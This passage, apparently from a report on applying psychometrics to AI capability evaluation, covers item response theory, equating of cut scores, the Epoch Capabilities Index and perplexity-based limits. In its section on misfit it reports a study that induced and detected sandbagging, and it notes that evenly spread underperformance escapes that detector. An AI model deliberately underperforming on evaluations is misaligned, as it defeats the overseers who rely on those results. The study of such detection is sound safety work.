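The scale was stable within the reference group. Leaving out any one of the nine models hardly changed the order of item difficulties (the lowest rank correlation was 0.978), and the omitted model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.08. Five models from other families provided a harder test. Seven of their 20 ability estimates, one per model for each of the four behaviours, fell outside the reference group's range. Inside the range, the adaptive estimate differed from the estimate using all the original items by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 units, depending on the behaviour. Outside the range,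 the average difference was as high as 0.74 units.

Ability estimates can be very uncertain at the far end of the scale. On refusing harmful requests, the strongest reference model had an ability of 1.05, while Falcon-H1R-7B's estimate was 4.91 from the adaptive test and 3.60 from all the original items. Adding the new items lowered it to 3.28 or 3.12, depending on which original items Wang and colleagues included. For another model and behaviour, the two final estimates were 2.96 and 2.35, with reported standard errors of 0.02 and 0.04. Those standard errors assume that the item difficulties and the Rasch model are exactly right. The 0.61 gap between the estimates is a better guide to the real uncertainty. A certifier who used the reported errors could clear a model that belongs above the cut.

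Generating items at the limit is a promising way to address saturation. But three of the four behaviours concern how a model tends to respond, and the fourth is ordinary instruction-following. A program can make a writing task harder by adding a word limit, but making a realistic virology task harder and grading it correctly probably still requires a virologist.

### One ability or several

Each of the item response models above represents a test taker's ability as a single number, so an AI model with higher ability has a better chance of answering each item correctly, provided the items' discriminations are positive. If a single number is not enough to describe what an AI model can do, a developer can measure its overall ability very precisely and still miss the specific ability that matters.

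A 100-item biology benchmark might have 90 items on general laboratory knowledge and 10 on modifying viruses. For simplicity, every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and the cut is at an ability of 1. A model with an ability of 0 in general biology and 3 in modifying viruses should get about 45 of the general items and 9.5 of the virus items right, for a total of 54.5%. Fitting a single ability to all 100 items gives an estimate of 0.18, with a standard error of 0.20 and an upper bound of 0.51. That bound is below the cut, so the developer clears the model, although its ability to modify viruses is two units above the cut. Adding another thousand general items would make the developer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

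Scoring the virus items separately would reveal the problem. There are only ten, so the standard error at an ability of 3 is about 1.5. That is far too large to clear the model and is a reason to write more virus items.

Researchers disagree about how often real models are this uneven. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single ability may describe language models better than it describes people, because the models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Hofmann and colleagues found some support for this within individual benchmarks, where allowing two to five abilities did not consistently improve the fit. But a single ability worked badly across benchmarks. One of their test models, Amber-6.7B, became less truthful during training, but when they put all six benchmarks on one scale, its general improvement raised its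 estimated ability and hid the decline.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that a single factor failed even more clearly on eight tests of safety behaviour. Among 134 models, it explained 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high score on one test often went with a low score on another. These tests measure behaviour rather than skill, so dangerous capabilities may involve fewer separate factors.

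Models with similar total scores can have different strengths, even within one benchmark. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy was better at ordering adjectives correctly and Smaug at logic puzzles about three objects.

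Luo and colleagues studied such differences by placing every model and item on a two-dimensional map and adjusting the Rasch formula for the distance between them. For a given overall ability and item difficulty, a model is more likely to solve an item that is closer to it on the map. If a model with average ability is close to a cluster of dangerous items, it could be more likely to solve them than its overall ability suggests.

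Much of the pattern had little to do with skill. Questions about following directions split into two clusters, one where the correct answer was "Yes" and one where it was "No". Some models did better when a particular answer was correct. Two models had totals that differed by 14, and removing the estimated effect of these answer categories moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions. An evaluator who finds a model unusually strong or weak on some group of items should therefore check the answer format before concluding anything about its abilities.

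### Independent items

Evaluators assume local independence when they multiply the probabilities of separate answers or add up the items' information. Local independence means that, among models of the same ability, getting one item right does not change the probability of getting another right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the lack of memory between questions in many language models does not guarantee local independence. For example, if two questions depend on the same obscure fact about a virus, a model that knows the fact will tend to get both right whatever its general ability.

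The information formula counts such a pair as two separate pieces of evidence. If the 50 items in the earlier example came in related groups with a design effect of 2.8, the standard error at an ability of 0 would be roughly 0.32 instead of 0.19.

### The same item for different models

Calibration also assumes invariance, which means that test takers of equal ability have the same chance of getting an item right, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call violations of this assumption differential item functioning.

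Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested the assumption in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by calibrating translated versions of the same questions separately. They gave school mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and general-knowledge questions in seven languages to 103. Agreement between the languages was moderate for difficulty and poor for discrimination. On the mathematics problems, it was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model, where 1 means an identical ordering of items.

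Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues used the items with the most stable difficulty to align the difficulty scales across languages, then looked for other items whose difficulty still shifted. They traced the instability to particular items rather than to whole languages. Evaluators could run the same check on models from different developers, or on models with and without special training in biology. An item that is hard for one model family may be easy for another because their training data differ.

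Unstable discrimination estimates are a problem because the information formula squares discrimination, which magnifies errors. If the true discrimination of the 50 items were 1.0 instead of 1.5, the standard error at an ability of 0 would be 0.28, 50% larger than the developer believed. This is one argument for the simpler Rasch model, which Wang and colleagues chose. When Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the general-knowledge items, the Rasch selection preserved the ranking of held-out models almost perfectly, while the two-parameter selection had a correlation of only 0.83.

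The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption on all of them. A cautious certifier could calculate the upper bound on an AI model's ability under both the Rasch model and one that lets discrimination vary, and clear the AI model only if both bounds fall below the threshold.

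### Too few distinct test takers

Researchers often calibrate human exams on thousands of people, but they rarely have that many language models to calibrate a benchmark, which can contain thousands of items. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking the same model a question repeatedly can reduce noise but doesn't add another test taker. The usual standard errors also treat related models as independent, even though two versions of one base model tend to make the same mistakes.

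Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unreliable a small calibration can be. They split their models into two halves, found the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the discrimination of the same items in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, because most had been selected for estimates that were high by chance. A developer who built a test from these items could understate its standard error by a factor of more than three. Adding priors that discouraged extreme values raised the share of discrimination kept to 68%.

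Researchers also try to make their calibration group more varied. Hofmann and colleagues left out fine-tuned and merged models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose 114 models so that any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated below 0.8. Excluding similar models gives a fairer picture of the items but leaves a smaller sample.

Calibration could require fewer models if it used the probability each model gives to the correct answer. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, calibration with these probabilities needed as few as two test takers, while calibration with right-or-wrong answers needed 30 to 60 times as many. However, the simulated probabilities had very little noise and followed the theory exactly, and companies often don't reveal these probabilities for their strongest models.

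### Using misfit to find faults

Answers that don't fit the theory can reveal errors in a benchmark. Land and Bikel used them to find wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the key, so if they are less likely to match it, the key may be wrong. For each item, Land and Bikel compared how well these two patterns fitted the answers of 114 models. Of the 200 items with the strongest sign of an error, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the judgements of several strong models.

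This kind of error is especially harmful in a rule-out evaluation because it lowers the scores of the strongest models. But a correct key can look wrong if a question contains a trap that catches strong models more often than weak ones. Land and Bikel didn't use their automated labels for GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, because judging its questions requires expertise. Virology questions would also require expertise, so a developer should have an expert review flagged items before removing them.

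The same approach works for individual models. Land and Bikel held the item parameters fixed and estimated each model's ability separately on each part of the benchmarks. For reward models, which developers train to judge other models' answers, these estimates typically differed from the model's own average by 0.2 to 0.5 units, and were higher on questions of preference and lower on factual ones. A certifier could use this method to look for a model whose ability on weapons-related items is well above its overall level.

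Person-fit statistics detect improbable patterns of answers across a whole test, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to catch sandbagging (deliberately misrepresenting one's abilities or behaviour in a test). They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes only for one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught at least 80% of this selective sandbagging.

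This kind of alarm can't distinguish a model that deliberately fails the weapons questions from one that was never taught the subject. It also can't detect a model that underperforms evenly on everything, because the pattern of its answers matches that of a weaker model. To detect this kind of underperformance, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to compare the model with an earlier estimate of its ability, which a developer testing a new model doesn't have.

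## Equating and linking scores across tests

A cut score applies only to the set of questions it was chosen for. When a developer replaces a saturated or leaked benchmark, 50% on the new test may indicate a quite different level of capability from 50% on the old one.

Suppose the capability threshold is an ability of 2, and the items on the old benchmark all have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model exactly at the threshold gets half of them right, so the cut score is 50%. Question writers aim for the same difficulty in the new benchmark, but its items turn out to have a difficulty of 2.5. A model at the threshold now scores only 32%. Sampling error aside, a developer who kept the 50% cut score would wrongly clear every model with an ability between 2 and 2.5. If the new items had been easier than the old ones, the same cut score would have wrongly flagged some models below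 the threshold.

### What equating requires

Exam boards deal with this problem whenever they replace last year's questions. Equating means adjusting scores from different forms of the same test so that people can use them interchangeably. Specialists in testing usually set at least four requirements:

1. Both forms measure the same construct.
2. Both forms are equally reliable.
3. The conversion is symmetric, so converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score.
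4. The result is equitable, which means that a test taker has no reason to prefer one form to the other.

The symmetry requirement rules out using regression to predict new scores from old ones. If two forms each have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, regression predicts that someone who scored 70 on the old form will score 66 on the new one. But it predicts that someone who scored 66 on the new form scored about 63 on the old, because each prediction moves towards the average. A developer who converted a cut score of 70 this way would set the new one four points too low and cause false alarms. A cut score of 30 would become 34, which would cause false clearances.

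Test forms that differ in reliability are not equitable, even if they are equally difficult. If a model's true score is 55% and the cut score is 50%, its raw score has about a 16% chance of falling below the cut on a 100-question form and about a 31% chance on a 25-question form of the same difficulty, so a developer who wants clearance would do better with the short form. The psychometrician Frederic Lord pointed out that strict equity is possible only if the forms are perfectly reliable or so alike that they don't need equating. In practice, exam boards write both forms to the same specification and accept a good approximation of equity.

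Linking is the broader term for any method of relating scores from different tests, including tests too different to be equated. American colleges use tables that match scores on the SAT and the ACT, two competing admissions tests. Scores are matched when about the same share of students who took both tests reached each one, but a particular student may do much better on one test than on the other.

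### Separating hard questions from weak test takers

If this year's candidates score lower than last year's, either the questions were harder or the candidates were weaker. Exam boards have two main designs for telling these apart.

In the equivalent-groups design, the board hands out the two forms at random. With thousands of candidates, the two groups have almost the same average ability, so any difference in average score comes from the forms. AI evaluators have far fewer test takers. If they randomly split 80 models into two groups of 40 and the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

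In the common-item design, different groups take different forms, but both forms contain some of the same questions, called anchor items. If the second group does better on the anchors, it is more able, and the exam board adjusts for that before comparing the difficulty of the remaining questions. The anchors should be a smaller version of the whole test, because anchors that cover only general biology can't show how two groups differ in virology.

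AI evaluators can often use a simpler design, running every model on both forms of the test. Unlike a person, a model with fixed weights and no memory between sessions doesn't get tired or learn from the first sitting. The evaluators need continued access to the older models and have to run them with the same tools and budget on both forms.

### Carrying a cut score to a new form

In this invented example, ten models take both forms, and the cut score on the old form is 60%.

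| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old form (%) | 20 | 28 | 35 | 41 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 66 | 74 | 80 |
| New form (%) | 14 | 20 | 26 | 31 | 35 | 41 | 47 | 57 | 67 | 72 |

Linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the average:

new score = new average + (new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation) × (old score − old average)

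Scores on the first test have an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points, while scores on the second have an average of 41% and a standard deviation of 18.6 points. A cut score of 60% on the first test therefore becomes 41 + (18.6 ÷ 18.7) × (60 − 50), or about 50.9%, on the second.

Equipercentile equating matches scores with the same rank instead. An old score of 60 is a quarter of the way from Model 7's score to Model 8's, so it matches the point a quarter of the way between their scores on the new form, which is 49.5%. Unlike a straight line, this method can represent a new form that is harder only for strong models. But it depends heavily on the few models near the cut, so exam boards use it with large groups and smooth the results.

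A certifier could take the lower of the two figures. Either figure is much better than leaving the mark at 60%, which would clear Model 8 even though the old test didn't.

In item response methods, each calibration has its own zero point, so evaluators use the anchors to put both calibrations on the same scale. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 0.5, 1.4 and 2.3 on the old scale and −0.4, 0.5 and 1.4 on the new one. Each is 0.9 lower on the new scale, so the evaluators add 0.9 to every difficulty and ability in the new calibration. (If the units differ too, they also have to rescale the values.) A new item with a difficulty of 1.3 on the new scale therefore has a difficulty of 2.2 on the old one. If the new form has 40 items with that difficulty and a discrimination of 1.5, and the threshold is still an ability of 2 on the old scale, a model at the threshold should get about 43% right,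 so the new cut score is 17 out of 40.

### When the linking items leak

Leaked questions usually cause false alarms, but leaks during equating are more dangerous, because they change the scale for models that come later.

Suppose the threshold is 2 and every item, anchor or new, has a true difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1. The models used for calibration have a true ability of 1, so they should get half of the items right.

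First suppose that these models have memorised some of the anchors and get 62% of them right, which makes their ability look like 1.5. They get half of the new items right, so the evaluators conclude that the new items have a difficulty of 1.5. Later, a clean model with an ability of 1.8 takes the new form and gets 69% right. Because the items look harder than they are, the evaluators place the model at 2.3 and refuse to clear it.

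If the anchors are clean but the new items have leaked, evaluators can clear a model that is above the threshold. For example, suppose the anchors correctly place the calibration models at an ability of 1. Because of the leak, these models get 62% of the new items right, so the evaluators underestimate the items' difficulty at 0.5. A later clean model with an ability of 2.3 gets 79% right, and the evaluators place it at 1.8, below the threshold.

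| What leaked to the calibration models | Later model's true ability | Where the evaluators place it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.8 | 2.3 | False alarm |
| New items | 2.3 | 1.8 | False clearance |

The false clearance happens because the later model was trained on fewer of the test questions than the models used to set the scale. A developer that removes test questions from its training data could therefore have its model wrongly cleared because other developers failed to do the same. If the anchors and the new items leak into training data equally, the two errors cancel for a later model trained on neither.

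Anchors can also drift without leaking. A laboratory technique that was obscure when the question was written may since have appeared in hundreds of tutorials. Evaluators look for drift by checking whether the anchors have all shifted by about the same amount. If a fourth anchor in the earlier example had fallen by 1.8 instead of 0.9, the average shift would be about 1.13, and every model in the new calibration would be placed 0.23 units too high. Dropping the odd anchor fixes this, but the check can't detect a problem if all the anchors leaked together, because they would all show the same wrong shift.

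Archived models allow a better check on the difficulty of new test items than is possible with human exams. A model that finished training before anyone wrote the items can't have memorised them, so its results show how hard they are. This works only if the model can solve some of the items.

Linking errors also accumulate with each replacement. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.15 units, a cut score carried through four links has a standard error of 0.30, not counting error in the model's own score. Linking each new form directly to the original, where possible, avoids some of this accumulation.

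### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some researchers link whole benchmarks instead of forms of the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. It applies the two-parameter curve from item response theory to average benchmark scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D))

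C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues' data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible combinations, so many pairs of models had few benchmarks in common. The method links them through other models and benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because they would have been poorly connected to the rest. They chose WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, as the zero point of the scale.

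The public index now uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports a 90% credible interval for every other model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after adjustments such as the one for guessing, so it has to keep adding harder benchmarks as models improve.

Ho and colleagues checked the index by comparing it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the index captures something general, although the two measures may share some flaws, since both favour tasks that a computer can grade.

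The fit between capability and time horizon is loose enough to affect whether a model can be certified as below a threshold. On the original scale, an increase of 0.1 in capability multiplies the predicted time horizon by about 1.45. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 of each other, equivalent to a factor of about two in predicted time horizon.

### Why the index is linking

In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

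The formula can convert a score on one benchmark into a score on the other. A score of 70% on ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability of about 149.4, and a model with that capability should score about 58% on WeirdML. The conversion is symmetric, since 58% on WeirdML converts back to 70% on ARC-AGI, but it isn't equating, because the two benchmarks test different skills. A model could be good at puzzles and poor at machine learning, so a developer with a cut score of 70% on ARC-AGI couldn't simply replace it with 58% on WeirdML.

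The differences between models are visible in the data. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Anthropic would therefore want a buyer to look at SWE-bench Verified but a certifier to look at GeoBench, because a lower score makes it easier to certify that a model is below a threshold.

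Combining whole benchmarks causes another problem that equating doesn't have. Each benchmark contributes one average score, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight without any new data. The averages also differ in reliability, because MMLU has about 16,000 questions and some specialist tests have a few dozen.

Even as a measure of general capability, the index is too imprecise to separate models with similar scores. Epoch AI estimated GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If a regulator set a cut score of 165 and required the top of the interval to be below it, GPT-5.5 Pro would pass and Fable 5 would not, even though their estimates differ by less than a point.

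A cut score on the index could also move after a developer has used it. Epoch AI periodically adds new results and refits the whole statistical model, so an AI system's score can change even if the system hasn't. A certifier would have to keep using one fixed version of the index or accept that a certificate might become invalid when the data change.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic began reporting its own version, the AECI, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The AECI combines Epoch AI's public results with Anthropic's internal ones, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and most of the models come from the public data. The two sets of results share only a few models and evaluations, so Anthropic warns that the AECI isn't directly comparable with the public index.

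Anthropic used the AECI mainly to find out whether progress was speeding up. The company fitted one straight line to its earlier frontier models and another to its later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. It tried three dates for the break between the lines, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

That range is wide partly because the lines pass through only a few models. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which left its score uncertain. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the selection of benchmarks, since another reasonable set could have made the model look stronger or weaker. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it produced false positives 38% of the time on average. Anthropic did repeat its analysis as of each earlier release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break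 in the trend when it came out.

The later report on Claude Opus 4.7 used a simpler comparison with the trend in Anthropic's frontier, which had been rising by about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it.

Any statement about the speed of progress also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Suppose three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 155. The second year's gain is 1.5 times the first. If a different but equally defensible scale put the third model at 150, the ranking would be the same but there would be no acceleration. The scores are closely related to METR's time horizons, which is some reassurance, but Fithian's results suggest that time horizons have the same problem.

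A slope ratio also can't show what caused a speed-up. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI compressing two years of progress into one, but Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers. METR later investigated with access to Anthropic's internal information and, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (interval 1.3 to 3) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

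For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported an AECI of 155.5 based on 11 evaluations, down from 25 in earlier launches. If the evaluations were independent and equally informative, this reduction would make the standard error about 50% larger. The choice of evaluations would also matter more. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 was between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in capability, and cleared it partly by comparison with them. A linked score can support such a comparison only if the gap between the models is large compared with the error.

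### What a general score says about a particular danger

A general score is most useful for deciding which models need closer testing. Suppose a model's general score predicts that it will get 35% on a virology test with a cut score of 50%, and that actual scores vary around such predictions with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 7% of such models would score above the cut. If the prediction were 45%, about 31% would. A developer could reasonably use these predictions to decide how urgently to run the virology test, but shouldn't use them in place of the test result.

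The prediction is least reliable for a model with unusual training, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained without dangerous biology texts. A developer could do the opposite and train a mediocre general model on a large collection of virology data, which would hardly change its index score.

One response is to give the index more dimensions. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it described the typical Claude model, which is good at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

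An index with four axes, such as programming, mathematics, vision and biology, would show more of these differences but would need far more data. Ho and colleagues had an average of 7.4 scores per model, which is fewer than two per axis. Each axis would also need its own zero point and unit, and its own benchmarks hard enough for the newest models. The axes depend on which benchmarks are included, so a statistical method can't produce an axis for evading DNA suppliers' checks unless a benchmark tests that ability.

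A certifier would also have to check each axis separately instead of adding the scores together. If a harm requires skill in both biology and programming, a model with a low enough upper bound on either axis lacks a necessary skill, however well it does on the other. If either skill alone is enough to cause the harm, the model has to be below the cutoff on both.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

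On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure AI models without benchmark questions. He called for common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

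Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual next token), summing over N tokens

Lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 40%, as a geometric average. OpenAI measures it on the base model, before the training that teaches a model to reason through problems, use tools and refuse requests.

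Measuring a model's loss on a fixed text requires no grader, and evaluators don't have to find the right prompt or tools. They can also use the same text for many generations of models, so they have less need to equate one test with the next. OpenAI published results for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

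*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics when their log-perplexity fell to about 0.76, and that further transformative abilities should appear at about 0.68 to 0.70. That range is a forecast, not a proposed limit. Pachocki also wrote that nobody may be testing for those abilities yet, which would make it hard to justify any particular limit in advance.

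Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

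| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index (AECI). Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. This gap is especially serious for a rule-out, because a model's ability can rise without any change in the measure.

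Kaplan's other two objections are that developers might respond to a limit by gaming the measure, and that they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. If developers knew the test text, they could easily game the measure by leaving similar text out of pretraining, which would raise the loss, and teaching the material afterwards.

IT之家 reports that Kaplan would prefer a combination of measures, including benchmarks of the finished model such as the ECI, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside companies. Pachocki had also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, so they disagree mainly about how much weight perplexity should carry.

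A common limit on loss would also need a common scale, because loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer divides text. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes equally well, but one divides them into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first might have a loss of 0.80 per token and the second a loss of 1.00, although the total is 200 for both. Dividing the total by bytes gives both models 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits, per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested using bits per byte to compare companies. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model with OpenAI's directly, at 0.819, only because it used the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI's own series may not account for a change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

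A score in bits per byte depends on how predictable the test text is. Code is easier to predict than poetry, and one company's code may be easier to predict than another's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are comparable, not their heights. A limit of 0.70 bits per byte on OpenAI's code therefore has no known equivalent on Anthropic's data.

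The companies could look for a conversion between their two scales without exchanging their private text. Each could run the same openly available models on its own sample and publish the results. Those models would link the scales, as shared models link benchmarks in the ECI. The conversion would be least certain for systems that score above the best shared model, which is where a limit on the strongest new systems would probably fall.

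## How high-stakes exams protect a cut score

Converting a cut score to a new test works only if the questions on both tests perform as expected. Organisations that license nurses or test applicants to graduate school have dealt with this problem for decades. They test hundreds of thousands of candidates a year, and companies earn money by helping those candidates pass. Many of these organisations now give each candidate a different selection of questions from an item pool, a large stock of questions of known difficulty, instead of using one fixed set.

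### The life of a question

Nurses in the United States must pass the NCLEX before they can practise. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) runs the exam. Its *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) describes how a question gets into the exam. Every three years, NCSBN studies what newly qualified nurses do at work and uses the results to decide how many questions each subject should have. Nursing instructors write the questions. A panel of practising nurses then checks that each question is accurate and reflects current practice.

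NCSBN first mixes each new question into real exams as an unscored pretest item. Candidates don't know which questions count, so they have reason to try equally hard on all of them. Once enough people have answered the question, NCSBN estimates its difficulty and keeps it only if it meets statistical standards.

A trial run needs enough test takers to measure each question's difficulty precisely. If 400 candidates whose ability matches a question's difficulty answer it, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is about 0.1 on the Rasch scale. With 40 AI models, it would be about 0.32. The test takers also have to be good enough, because if nobody can answer a question, the results look the same whether it is broken or very hard. A trial run on strong programmers might have exposed many of the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro before anyone relied on the scores, but one on weak models would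 not have.

Exam boards keep checking a question's difficulty after it goes live. Suppose 500 candidates have an ability equal to a question's original difficulty, so about half of them should get it right. If 300 do, that is 4.5 standard errors above the expected 250. The question may have leaked, or nursing schools may have started teaching the topic better. Either way, the old difficulty is wrong, so the board has to recalibrate or retire the question. If 12 of 20 AI models at that ability got the question right, the share would also be 60%, but chance alone would produce a result at least that high about a quarter of the time. AI evaluators therefore can't rely on answer statistics to find a leaked question and have to search for copies of it directly.

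### Limiting how often a question appears

An adaptive test tends to wear out its best questions. If the computer always picks the most informative item, a few items with high discrimination appear in test after test while most of the pool goes unused. Testing specialists track the exposure rate, which is the share of test takers who see a given item. Averaged over the pool, it can't be lower than this:

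average exposure rate = questions per test ÷ questions in the pool

If a computer draws each 60-question test from a pool of 300, a question appears on average in 20% of tests, whatever selection method it uses. This average exposure rate falls to 2% with a pool of 3,000. On a fixed benchmark it is 100%, because every model gets every question.

Exposure control prevents individual items from going far above the average. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), discusses two approaches. The popular one was randomisation, in which the computer finds several good items and picks one of them at random. The other, which J. B. Sympson and R. D. Hetter proposed in 1985, gives each item its own probability of appearing once the computer has selected it:

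exposure rate = share of tests in which the computer selects the item × probability of using it once selected

Suppose the computer would select an item for half of all candidates, and the test designers want no more than 20% to see it. They set the second probability, that the item is shown once selected, to 0.4. The computer then randomly sets the item aside 60% of the times it selects it and considers the next best one. This means the next item is selected more often, so the designers simulate thousands of tests, adjust the probabilities and repeat until no item exceeds the limit. As *What is the Sympson-Hetter Item Exposure Control?* explains, a very hard item that only the top 4% of students would see needs no restriction, and its probability can stay at 1.

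Limiting item exposure makes results slightly less precise, because candidates don't always get the most informative question. An overall limit can also miss overuse at one level of ability. An item with an overall exposure rate of 20% might go to every one of the strongest 20% of candidates, who could then tell each other about it. *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* proposes limiting exposure separately at each level of ability. AI evaluators would need to do the same, because the newest models are close together in ability and an adaptive test would keep giving them the same hard questions. An exposure rate averaged over old and new models would hide this repetition.

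Later methods work better than Sympson and Hetter's. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009) tested three methods and found that Sympson and Hetter's was the worst at keeping items under the exposure limit, while all three were almost equally precise. It recommended a method that makes overused items temporarily ineligible, which also saves time. But no method can make up for a small pool. *Three Practical Issues for Modern Adaptive Testing Item Pools* found that a pool as large as six to eight paper tests could support an adaptive test of about half the usual length, but warned that such pools might not keep exposure low enough for security if people could take the test at any time.

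### How Kaplan memorised the GRE

That warning was based on simulations, but the danger turned out to be real. ETS first offered the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), its admissions test for graduate schools, on computer in November 1992. A year later it made that version adaptive, according to The Dartmouth's *Computerized GRE halted* (1995). The paper version was given four times a year with new questions each time, but students could take the computer version almost any day.

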